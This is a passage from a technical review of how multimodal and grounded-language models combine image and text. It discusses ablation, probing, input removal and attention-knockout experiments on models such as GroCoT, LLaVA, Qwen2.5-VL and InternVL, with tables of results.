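| B2 | "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 59.3 | 86.0 |
| C1 | A third clause about the target | 75.9 | 76.3 |
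| C2 | A clause about an object in another clause | 25.5 | 27.3 |

### One change, four effects

For ReaSCAN, Sikarwar and colleagues also changed how the network encodes boxes. A box covers several cells, and its corner cell may contain another object. The original encoding adds the two objects' vectors, so a red circle in the corner of a blue box gets a similar vector to a blue circle in the corner of a red box. GroCoT encodes the box's colour and size in separate positions in the vector.

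They trained all eight combinations of the three changes. The table gives the effect of the new box encoding, in points, for each combination of the other two changes.

| Other changes present | A2 before | A2 after | Effect on A2 | Effect on B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 70.7 | +11.8 | +7.1 |
| Row and column numbers | 75.2 | 76.7 | +1.5 | +6.9 |
| Attention within each stream | 87.6 | 79.6 | −8.0 | +11.2 |
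| Both | 90.9 | 93.1 | +2.2 | +13.3 |

On B2, where every command involves a box, the new encoding always helps. On A2 it looks important, irrelevant or harmful, depending on the starting network. Removing it from the finished GroCoT loses 2.2 points, while adding it to the original network gains 11.8.

Statisticians call this an interaction. For two changes, it is the effect of one when the other is present, minus its effect when the other is absent:

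$$\text{interaction}=(y_{AB}-y_B)-(y_A-y_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the score with neither change, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the scores with only change A and only change B, and $y_{AB}$ is the score with both. The interaction between the box encoding and within-stream attention on A2 is −8.0 − 11.8 = −19.8 points.

These figures may contain a lot of noise. Sikarwar and colleagues average three runs but do not report how much the runs differed. Kamali and Kordjamshidi retrained a network very close to GroCoT and got 91.8% on A2, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If all eight versions varied that much, the standard error of a difference between two of them would be

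$$6.5\times\sqrt{2/3}\approx 5.3\text{ points}$$

The 8.0-point loss would then be only 1.5 standard errors and the 11.8-point gain only 2.2, both below the 2.8 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The 28.7-point gain from adding attention within each stream to the original network would still be far beyond noise.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi found a much clearer interaction. They used a parser to link each word to the words it depends on, such as "small" to "circle", and let words attend only to words they were linked to. They also tried using the same weights in every encoder layer. On C1, which adds a third clause, the results were:

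| Network | Score on C1 |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 75.9 ± 1.4 |
| Syntax masks only | 75.3 ± 1.8 |
| Shared weights only | 66.3 ± 6.7 |
| Both | 92.6 ± 1.5 |

The masks have no effect on their own, and sharing weights seems to hurt, but using both adds almost 17 points. The interaction is 26.8 points, more than six standard errors. Kamali and Kordjamshidi would have rejected both changes if they had tested each one separately. They suggest that masking slows learning and that sharing weights offsets this because the network has fewer parameters to learn.

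### Finding the target or reaching it

A network can fail on these tasks by picking the wrong object or by producing the wrong actions on the way to the right one. To tell these apart, Sikarwar and colleagues froze GroCoT's trained encoder and trained one linear layer on its output to predict which of the 36 cells contained the target. This layer scored between 70% and 96% on the first six ReaSCAN splits and 27.7% on C2, following the same pattern as the full network. When the full network failed, the linear layer also chose the wrong cell 88% of the time.

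They then added the number of the target's cell to each command and retrained the network. It scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN split, including C2, so almost all the difficulty there lies in finding the target. With the same change on gSCAN, the network scored 0% on splits D and G and 23.4% on H, so it fails on those splits even when the command gives the target's location.

The linear layer is weaker evidence than the retraining. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn that a network does not necessarily use what researchers can read from its internal states. They describe a Transformer that failed on new combinations because it did not use the task's hidden variables, even though its states contained them. A linear layer can also miss information that the states contain. On A2 it finds the target in 85.7% of cases,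 while the full network gets the whole action sequence right in 93.1%, so the decoder must help find the target.

The linear layer provides a second measurement of the new box encoding's effect on A2. Combined with attention within each stream, the encoding raised the score by 5.2 points on this measure but lowered it by 8.0 on the full task. Combined with the row and column numbers, it lowered the score by 15.3 points on this measure but raised it by 1.5 on the full task. If the box encoding really conflicted with attention within each stream, both measures should show it. The reversal suggests that results on A2 vary a good deal from one training run to the next.

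### A test set that training does not prepare for

All eight versions of the network score between 20.8% and 27.3% on C2. Sikarwar and colleagues traced the low scores to the training data, so the scores don't necessarily mean that the versions can't handle nested clauses.

A training command might be "push the green circle that is in the same row as a red box and in the same column as a blue square". Both clauses describe the green circle. C2 replaces the "and" with another "that is", so the last clause describes the red box. But in training, a clause after either "that is" or "and" always describes the first object. If a network learns English only from these commands, nothing trains it to treat the two connectors differently.

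Sikarwar and colleagues confirmed this by changing the second "that is" in every C2 command back to "and". GroCoT gave the same answer in 93% of cases. It also got 99% of the reworded commands right, so it had followed a consistent reading that the training data allowed. They then trained a network on 100,000 ordinary examples and 6,000 from C2, and it scored 85.6% on commands with one more level of nesting.

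Results from other systems fit this explanation. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) appears to report the latest published scores on ReaSCAN. Its system uses a large language model to translate each command into a small logical program, then a separate network to look for the target, and it finds the right object in 95.9% of C2 cases. The language model had already learned in pretraining what "that is" means. Spilsbury and colleagues reached up to 71% without any pretrained model by supplying worked examples with each command. Systems can therefore reach the intended reading, but the training data do not favour it, and a low score on C2 is weak evidence about an architecture.

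Splits V and VI don't have this flaw. GroCoT learned from the same training data as the original network and solved both, so the data contain enough information about the missing directions.

### How one attention head finds the red cylinder

Sikarwar and colleagues designed a much simpler task called RefEx to see how attention combines words with objects. The model takes a command such as "red cylinder" and picks the matching cell from a grid of 36. It has one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward network. Each cell's vector initially has a one for the object's colour, a one for its shape and zeros elsewhere.

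The network computes its answer in four steps:

1. Each cell forms a query, and each word and cell forms a key. The score between a cell and a word is high if the object has the property that the word names.
2. The softmax turns each cell's scores into attention weights over the two words and 36 cells.
3. The head adds the weighted values to the cell's vector.
4. The network sums the entries of each cell's final vector and picks the cell with the highest total.

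The total for cell $i$ is

$$L_i=2+\sum_j w_{ij}c_j$$

The 2 comes from the ones for colour and shape. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much cell $i$ attends to token $j$, and $c_j$ is how much that token adds to the total per unit of weight. In the trained network, other cells contribute almost nothing, which leaves only the two words:

$$L_i\approx 2+w_{i,\text{red}}\,c_{\text{red}}+w_{i,\text{cylinder}}\,c_{\text{cylinder}}$$

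Suppose that a matching word adds 10 to the denominator of the softmax and every other token adds 1. The two words then receive these shares of a cell's attention:

| Object in the cell | Matching words | Share of attention on the two words |
|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 2 | 20/56 ≈ 0.36 |
| Red circle | 1 | 11/47 ≈ 0.23 |
| Blue cylinder | 1 | 11/47 ≈ 0.23 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/38 ≈ 0.05 |

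If both words have the same positive $c$, the red cylinder gets the highest total. The other cells contribute nothing, but they still matter because they take up the attention that does not go to a word. The matches in this example also can't be too strong, because if a single match took nearly all of a cell's attention, a second match could add almost nothing.

The network matches colour and shape separately, so it can identify a red cylinder even if none appeared in training. It scored 100% on new combinations, and also when commands included a size. Commands that relate two objects needed a second layer, which raised accuracy on one held-out combination from 31.9% to 99.4%. The useful attention in the two-word task is cross-modal, since it runs from cells to words, and it allows this small network to handle new combinations.

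Sikarwar and colleagues then wrote a simplified table of scores by hand, covering every pair of tokens and giving high values where a word matches an object. When this table replaced the learned one, the network still answered every test correctly. This result supports a much stronger claim than an ablation could, because removing the head would show that the network needs it but not how it works. Without the head, every cell would have a total of 2, and accuracy would fall to one in 36. In some training runs the words' contributions $c_j$ were negative, so the pattern of matches had to change as well. The tables of scores show this difference between networks, but an ablation would give the same result for both kinds.

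The construction covers a two-word task with neatly separated colours and shapes, and Sikarwar and colleagues have not extended it to GroCoT. Ablating and probing a network of GroCoT's size is still much easier than describing it fully.

### Objects that are never the answer

RefEx also produced a failure that may help explain splits V and VI. At first, the network did badly when the target was a green square but perfectly when it was a red circle. This was surprising because green squares had appeared in the background during training, while red circles had never appeared. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that the network had learned never to choose a green square. When they cut the number of green squares in the background by about 75% and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 100%.

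The same thing happens on ReaSCAN's A2 split, where red squares appear in training only as background objects. A network trained on 200,000 examples without red squares did better on A2 than one trained on the full set of around 500,000.

The spatial-relation data could teach a similar rule. In a training example about "a blue square west of a red circle", a second blue square may lie north of the same circle. Split V removes from training the cases where the target is north of its reference, so an object in that position is always a distractor during training. A network could learn to rule out objects there, and would then rule out the correct target on split V. The same could happen on split VI with targets south-west of their reference. This would be a specific form of the overfitting that Qiu and colleagues suspected, and -X may have avoided it because it was worse at relating words to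 cells.

GroCoT was trained on the same data and did not fail, so the distractors cannot be the only cause. GroCoT's design may have made the rule harder to learn, or the version selected using held-out examples may not have learned it. Retraining the original network without those distractors would test the idea directly, but no one appears to have published that experiment, or one that removes cross-modal attention from GroCoT.

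## Removing part of the image or text instead of the attention

Retraining takes a separate training run for every variant, which is far too expensive for most current vision-language models. Input ablation needs no training because it changes only the image or text. Cross-modal attention still runs, but it has less information to pass between them.

Removing part of the image or text tests whether the answer depends on the removed information, whatever route it takes through the network. In a LLaVA-type model, blanking the whole image therefore measures the combined effect of all the information that cross-modal attention carries.

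### Images help with words more than words help with images

In 2021, Frank and colleagues used input ablation to compare how much images help models predict words and how much words help them classify image regions. They tested five models that extend the language model BERT to images: the two-stream LXMERT and ViLBERT, and the single-stream VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five started from BERT's weights and were trained on the same captioned images.

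The test data came from Flickr30k Entities, a set of captioned photographs in which people have linked phrases in the captions to the objects they describe. In one test, a model had to fill in a hidden word, such as "girl" in a caption about a tennis player, given the full image, the image without the regions showing the player, or no image. In the reverse test, a model had to predict what kind of object a hidden region contained, given the full caption, the caption without the matching phrase, or no caption.

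Removing the whole image worsened word prediction by up to 25%. Removing all the text worsened image-region prediction by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the matching phrase worsened it by 0.5% to 3%. The word and region percentages come from different loss functions, so they are not strictly comparable. But Frank and colleagues trained a version of UNITER that predicts regions with the same kind of loss as words, and removing all the text raised that loss by only 4%.

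As a text-only control, BERT was trained further on the captions alone and had a loss of 5.39 bits on the hidden words. The five models generally had a lower loss than this with the image but a higher one without it. They had come to depend on the image even for words that a text-only network could predict from the caption. Comparing their loss with the image to BERT's loss would therefore give a figure smaller than 25% for what images add to the task.

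Frank and colleagues suspect that noisy labels explain why text helped so little with regions. The models had learned the region classes from an automatic object detector, whose top label matched the human one in only 38% of the cases where a comparison was possible. A caption that mentions a girl is little help in predicting the training label if that label is wrong. Changing the loss, the starting weights or the order of training made no difference. Scoring the models against human labels made no difference either, which fits the explanation because the models had still learned from the noisy labels. Frank and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by training a model on accurate labels.

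Other tasks show the opposite imbalance. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, review studies of modality collapse, in which a model neglects one modality, usually the image, but still scores well. In one navigation task, masking the text lowered performance sharply, but masking all the visual tokens did not.

### When the removed object is still in the input

Removing only the matching object hurt word prediction much less than removing the whole image. The models might rely mostly on the general scene, or the object might still have been in the input, because the detector supplies 36 regions per image and many of them overlap. After the region around the girl is removed, a larger region showing her and the tennis court may remain.

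Whether a region counts as overlapping depends on the measure. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU). Frank and colleagues used intersection over target (IoT) instead:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad\qquad \text{IoT}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the target region, $B$ is another region, and the bars denote area. Suppose the target covers 100 pixels and lies inside a region of 1,000 pixels. The IoU is 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.5 would leave the larger region in place, even though it shows the whole object. The IoT is 1, so the same cutoff would remove the larger region.

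Object ablation removed more regions and did more damage at lower cutoffs. At the lowest cutoffs, it accounted for more of the total effect than the rest of the image did. But a low cutoff also removes regions that mainly show other things, so no cutoff cleanly separates the object from its surroundings.

### Removing the whole image from current models

Some newer benchmarks are almost impossible without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks and then repeated the test without the images and other media. The score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Without the media, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 tasks all three times, which suggests that most of these passes were lucky guesses.

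Guessing can also make a benchmark look easier to solve from text than it is. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models answered 4,751 questions without the image, and at least one of them was right on 46%. If $n$ models guess independently among $k$ options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

If five models guess independently on a yes/no question, the chance that at least one is right is 97%, but at least one model was right on only 86% of the yes/no questions. For multiple-choice questions, the figure was 61%, compared with 70% expected from guessing. The open-ended questions provide better evidence because blind guessing rarely succeeds on them, and at least one model was right on 17.5% of these.

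The result also depends on what researchers put in place of the image and what they tell the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when it only asked the question. In *EngIntervene* (2026), five models scored 4 to 20 points lower on engineering questions when given images from other questions than when given no image, and they described components that appeared only in the wrong images. A drop after swapping images therefore includes the effect of misleading the model as well as the loss of the right information.

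### Removing one object from LLaVA's input

Neo and colleagues looked for the visual tokens that carry information about a particular object in LLaVA-1.5. They selected photographs with fewer than four labelled objects, including a small one that appeared only once. They then covered that object with noise and kept the image only if the model recognised the object before the noise was added but not after, which left 4,318 images.

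The second filter excludes images in which the context is enough to identify the object, as a keyboard may suggest a computer mouse. This makes the test better for locating the information but unsuitable for estimating how often the model relies on an object's appearance in ordinary photographs.

Neo and colleagues then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token. They measured how many correct answers became wrong in three tests: describing the image, answering "Is there a … in this image?", and answering questions such as "What is on the bed?" The last test used 100 hand-picked images. For comparison, they also replaced random tokens and tokens that a gradient-based method rated most important for the answer "Yes".

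| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description (% lost) | Yes/no (% lost) | Open question (% lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Selected by gradient | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |

Replacing 33 tokens in and around the object's position did far more damage than replacing 40 random ones, and more than replacing the 40 selected by the gradient method. Information about the object is therefore concentrated in and around its position in the image. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern with larger drops of 83%, 86% and 96% for the object and adjacent tokens.

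Including the adjacent tokens more than doubled the effect, probably because of another form of leakage between regions. Patches exchange information inside the image encoder, before the language model receives them, so a token for the grass next to a dog may carry information about the dog. Covering the dog in the original picture prevents this, but replacing its tokens after the encoder does not.

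The object's own tokens also seem to repeat much of the same information. Replacing 250 tokens at random removes about 43% of the image, including, on average, five or six of the object's 12.6 tokens. The model still named the object in about three quarters of its descriptions. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly found that partly damaging images with noise often had little effect, while removing the image completely usually made performance collapse.

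### Naming an object and finding its position

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) used the same replacement to compare two tasks. In one, the models listed the objects in a photograph, and in the other they gave the coordinates of a box around one of them. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded a threshold, and the score is the accuracy averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

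| Model | Task | Full image (%) | Object tokens replaced (%) | Similar share of random tokens replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Listing | 58.1 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Locating | 35.3 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Listing | 65.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Locating | 47.0 | 7.4 | 45.3 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | Listing | 83.3 | 33.2 | 83.0 |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | Locating | 72.6 | 11.3 | 70.5 |

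Both tasks depend on the object's tokens, and locating depends on them more. The pattern was the same on a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC. But replacing only the inner tokens of each object, which left a border one token wide, lowered the scores by less than 4 points, so the border tokens apparently contain enough information for both tasks.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the tokens within each object. This had almost no effect on how well the two LLaVA models located objects. They conclude that models use an object's tokens to determine the area it occupies, largely regardless of how its parts are arranged. The evidence is much weaker for InternVL, whose score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%.

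InternVL receives each image twice, as a small overall view and as a set of detailed tiles. Replacing the object's tokens only in the overall view lowered the listing score by 9.5 points, and replacing them only in the tiles lowered it by 6.6. Replacing them in both lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. For listing objects, this is what redundancy would produce, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the views as complementary rather than redundant. Either view is usually enough, so removing one at a time greatly understates how much the model relies on the object.

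The form of the question also affects the models' answers. After Schaumlöffel and colleagues edited an object out of the picture, the models still said it was there in 56% to 70% of cases when asked a yes/no question, but named it in 27% to 45% when asked to list all objects. A similar tendency to answer "yes" may explain why the yes/no test showed the smallest drops in LLaVA-1.5.

### Spatial relations survive the removal of an object

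In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs to locate two objects precisely to say how they are positioned relative to each other. They used 614 photographs, each showing a target object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind a reference object. The model had to locate each object and choose the relation from four options. LLaVA-1.5 7B got only 24.8% of the relations right, about the same as guessing, so the informative results come from Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

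| Tokens replaced in Qwen2.5-VL | Target located (%) | Reference located (%) | Relation correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and adjacent tokens | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and adjacent tokens | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw a correct box around the target, but it still got nearly 95% of the relations right. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs only the coarse layout of the scene for this task. But they replaced one object at a time, and the model may sometimes be able to guess the relation from the position of the other. If the reference is usually in the middle of the image, a target on the left side is probably to the left of the reference. Replacing both objects at once would test this.

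That shortcut does not explain why the model did not need the target. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a likely reason in a related model, Qwen2-VL 7B. They showed it three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. They then used activation patching to swap the information about left and right while keeping the colours in place. Patching only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. When they also patched the strips of background around the squares, the model switched to the colour on the opposite side.

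The image encoder had therefore spread information about the order of the squares into the background. If the same happens in Qwen2.5-VL, replacing an object's tokens removes much of the information about what the object is but leaves information about where it is. This spreading would explain why replacing the adjacent tokens did more damage.

Cui and colleagues then removed information about the squares' order from the visual tokens. They took each square's tokens from an image with that square alone in the middle, and the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. Further patching showed that the language model was now computing the order itself in its middle layers. It also does this to a lesser extent in ordinary runs, where the encoder's information dominates. The score after ablation therefore partly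 reflects a backup process that matters much less when the input is complete.

### Replaced tokens can take in information again

A token replaced at the input can still take in information from earlier tokens in every layer and pass it to later tokens.

Replacing a model's inputs and blocking attention to them can have very different effects. In *Chain of Spatial Thoughts*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use special tokens that collect information about the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and tested it on questions about videos of indoor spaces. Replacing the input vectors of these tokens with zeros or random numbers lowered the score only slightly, from 68.9 to between 68.6 and 68.8. Preventing the model from attending to the same tokens while it generated the answer lowered the score from 63.4 to 55.3. The second baseline is lower because blocking attention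 required a different implementation.

The input vectors only mark each token's type. The tokens get their spatial information later, through attention to the video frames, so replacing the input vectors doesn't remove it. The first test alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use these tokens.

Visual tokens already contain image information at the input, so replacing them does more damage, but they can also take in more information from other tokens. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-VL performed so well without an object's original tokens. When Liu and colleagues instead blocked attention to the object tokens in every layer, the model's accuracy on spatial relations clearly fell.

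## Blocking attention between image and text in a trained model

Attention knockout leaves every token in place and removes only chosen links between tokens, so it can test one route at a time.

### The procedure

A knockout experiment has five steps:

1. Run the trained model on an image and a question, and record the answer and its probability.
2. Choose the reading positions, the source positions and the layers to block.
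3. In those layers, add minus infinity to the attention score of every link from a reading position to a source position, in all heads.
4. Run the model again on the same input.
5. Compare the new probability of the original answer with the old one.

Most studies block attention between image and text in a window of neighbouring layers and move the window through the model one layer at a time. The resulting curve shows at what depth the block does most damage when this attention stays open in all other layers. Other studies block every layer after a cutoff, to test whether the model still needs cross-modal attention beyond that depth. In one experiment, *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) does this to attention from language to video, so the model can take in the video only in its first layers.

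The usual measure is the relative change in the answer's probability:

$$\text{relative change}=100\times\frac{p_{\text{blocked}}-p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the change is −60%, even if the model still gives the same answer.

Geva and colleagues used such curves to work out the order in which information reaches the final position in text-only models. In prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention from the final position to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. This drop came in earlier layers than the drop from blocking attention to the subject. They concluded that the final position takes in the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject ("Beats Music") afterwards.

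### From the image to the question, then to the answer

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to four LLaVA models. Their questions come from GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and are of six types:

| Question type | Example | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed | 1,000 |
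| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right | 964 |
| Compare | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color | 570 |
| Logical | Are there either women or men that are running? | No | 991 |
| Open attribute | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left | 1,000 |

For each model, they analysed only the questions it had answered correctly. Their main results come from blocking attention in windows of nine layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

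Blocking the question's tokens from the image lowered the answer's probability at two depths. In the first layers (about 0 to 4), the drop averaged about 60% across all six question types. Near layer 10, it averaged about 21% for the three "choose" types and the open attribute questions, and less for the other two. Blocking the final token from the question lowered the probability in the middle layers, by up to about 30% when the model had to choose an attribute. Blocking the final token from the image had a slight effect on the open attribute questions and little on the rest.

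These results suggest that visual information in LLaVA reaches the final token mainly through the question's tokens, which receive it in the lower layers and pass it on in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues then split the image into patches that contain the objects in the question and patches that don't. Blocking the patches without those objects accounted for most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the later one. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the scene and then details relevant to the question. The result stayed the same when they left out patches with unusually large vectors, which may hold information about the whole image.

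The windows locate these stages only roughly, since a drop plotted at layer 4 comes from blocking layers 0 to 8. After the block on the first layers ends, the question's tokens can attend to the image in more than 30 later layers, but the answer still suffers. The model apparently can't fully make up later for what it missed early, so the 60% doesn't measure the share of visual information that enters in the first layers. The effect of blocking these layers varies in size even between closely related models, and was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

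Two other measurements support the order of events. Zhang and colleagues converted the final token's vector into word probabilities after every layer. The probability of the right answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network, just after the question's tokens had taken in the visual details. When they deleted the image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, accuracy stayed intact on the six question types and running time fell by about 40%.

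Model families differ in the layers at which they draw information from an object's tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked all tokens after the image from attending to an object's tokens, four layers at a time. Performance fell most when the blocked layers were early to middle in the LLaVA models and middle to later in InternVL.

### Naming an object in the picture

Neo and colleagues got a different result for the direct pathway. They asked LLaVA-1.5 their 100 hand-picked questions, such as "What is on the bed?", and began its answer with "It is a", so that the next word had to name the object. They then blocked the final token from attending to different parts of the image, either in windows of about ten layers or in all layers at once. The table gives the share of performance that remained.

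| Image tokens hidden from the final token | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All the others | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Blocking attention to the object and its neighbours in every layer reduced performance by a third, and layers 15 to 24 mattered most. Blocking it in all layers did much more harm than blocking it in any one window of layers, so the final token can probably get information about the object at several depths. The effect was also strongest in the middle to late layers of a second model, LLaVA-Phi-3.

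Neo and colleagues also tested an earlier suggestion that these models summarise the image in the last row of its tokens. Blocking that row from attending to the rest of the image had no effect in any window.

In their input ablation, replacing the tokens in and around the object made 87% of the correct answers to the same questions wrong. Blocking only the final token's attention to those tokens made just 33% wrong. In many cases, then, the information about the object probably reached the final token by another route, which could have been through the question, the words "It is", or other image tokens.

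### Why the two results differ

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image has little direct influence on the final token, and Neo and colleagues that the final token takes information about objects directly from the image. Both studied LLaVA-1.5, but their experiments differed in several ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Neo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Six question types, three of which offer a choice of answers | Naming an object that the question doesn't mention |
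| Questions | About 5,500 | 100 |
| Measure | Change in the answer's probability | Share of performance that remains |
| Hidden from the final token | The whole image | Parts of the image |
| Layers | Windows of nine | Windows of about ten, and all layers |

The difference in measures does not explain why the two studies conflict. Probability usually changes before accuracy does when attention is blocked, so Zhang and colleagues should have been more likely to detect an effect, especially since they also hid more of the image. The difference between windows of nine and ten layers is too small to matter much, and on one question type Zhang and colleagues found no important direct flow even with windows of 15. Neo and colleagues found their largest effect when they blocked all layers, but they also found a loss of 18% with a single window.

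The task is a more likely explanation. When a question offers "wood or metal", the tokens for both answers can take in visual evidence for or against each one, and the final token can then get the answer from them. "What is on the bed?" contains no token for the answer, so the final token may have to get it from the image. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues saw a direct effect only on the open attribute questions, which don't list the possible answers.

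A third experiment also found a strong direct effect when models had to name an object. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, showed four models a picture of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle. The models had to begin their answer with "The fruit in the image is" and the fruit's name. One version of the knockout blocked attention to the image only from the token about to produce the name. The other blocked it from every token after the image, which also closes the text-mediated pathway.

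| Model | No block (% correct) | Direct links blocked at the name | All links blocked at the name | All links blocked at the opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking only the direct links lowered every model's score by at least 18 points. In the two 7B models, this was at least half of the loss from blocking all links. The smallest model did worse with only the direct links blocked than with all links blocked. Missing information alone can't explain this, so some of the errors come from the disruption itself. In the direct-only condition, the model more often denied that there was a fruit or used a noun from the maths puzzle, as in "the fruit in the image is money".

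The task explanation is still incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues found no clear direct effect on the comparison questions, whose answers don't appear in the question either. A better test would be to ask the same model about the same pictures with and without a list of possible answers. Knockout also can't show which route a model uses when both are open. Salazar and colleagues later addressed that question with activation patching.

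### Describing a whole image

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that the tokens of a prompt such as "describe the image" are essential to the model's use of visual information, even though the prompt names nothing in the picture. They tested InternVL2-76B on 80 photographs and checked the main results on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Because the output is a paragraph, they had a language model list the objects in the normal description and in the one produced under knockout. The score is

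$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of objects in both descriptions, $FN$ the number that the knockout removed and $FP$ the number that appeared only under knockout. In one example, the normal description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, while the description under knockout mentioned only the pigeon. That gives a score of 2/(2 + 0 + 2) = 0.5. The practical maximum is about 0.8, because the judging model doesn't always list the same objects for equivalent descriptions.

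| Links blocked | Score |
|---|---|
| From the answer's tokens to the image, in all layers | 0.4 |
| From the prompt's tokens to the image, in all layers | 0 |
| Any of these links, but only outside layers 20–40 | 0.75 to 0.81 |

With the direct pathway from the image to the answer blocked, the model still named the main objects and some of their positions, but it left out details such as the bagel and invented others. The prompt's tokens must therefore have held a fair amount of information about the scene. The score of zero is harder to interpret. When the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the image, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't describe images, although the answer's tokens could still attend to the image. The model evidently needs the prompt's tokens to attend to the image before it will attempt a description, but a refusal doesn't show how much visual detail those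 tokens carry.

Attention links in layers 20 to 40 were almost enough on their own, and blocking attention only after layer 40 had little effect. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt's tokens hold an overall summary of the image, while the answer's tokens get finer details directly from the image in the middle layers. This fits both Zhang and colleagues' work, where the text-mediated pathway still worked, and the direct effect in Neo and colleagues' object-naming task.

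In another experiment, they asked InternVL2 yes/no questions about images while giving it only part of what it had stored when describing them. It averaged 61% correct with the prompt's tokens alone and 62% with only the 2% of image tokens that received the most attention. With both it reached 77%, against 85% for the full model. Guessing would give about 50%, so using both raised accuracy by slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

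Kaduri and colleagues also found that the answer's tokens give the image a high share of their attention in roughly the first five layers. The share then falls sharply and rises moderately in the middle layers. If question tokens in LLaVA follow a similar pattern, a knockout would increase the weights on the remaining text most in the first layers. Those larger weights could account for part of the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues found there.

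### Choosing between two descriptions of a video

In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a prompt need to attend to a video. They gave 100 videos to Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B, along with pairs of Italian sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. The prompt listed both sentences as options A and B, with an instruction to choose the correct description. They scored the model by inserting each sentence in turn as the answer and checking which was more probable.

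They blocked the links in all layers and tested all 1,600 pairs of each kind, including those the model normally got wrong. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Text that can't attend to the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
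| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Answer | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

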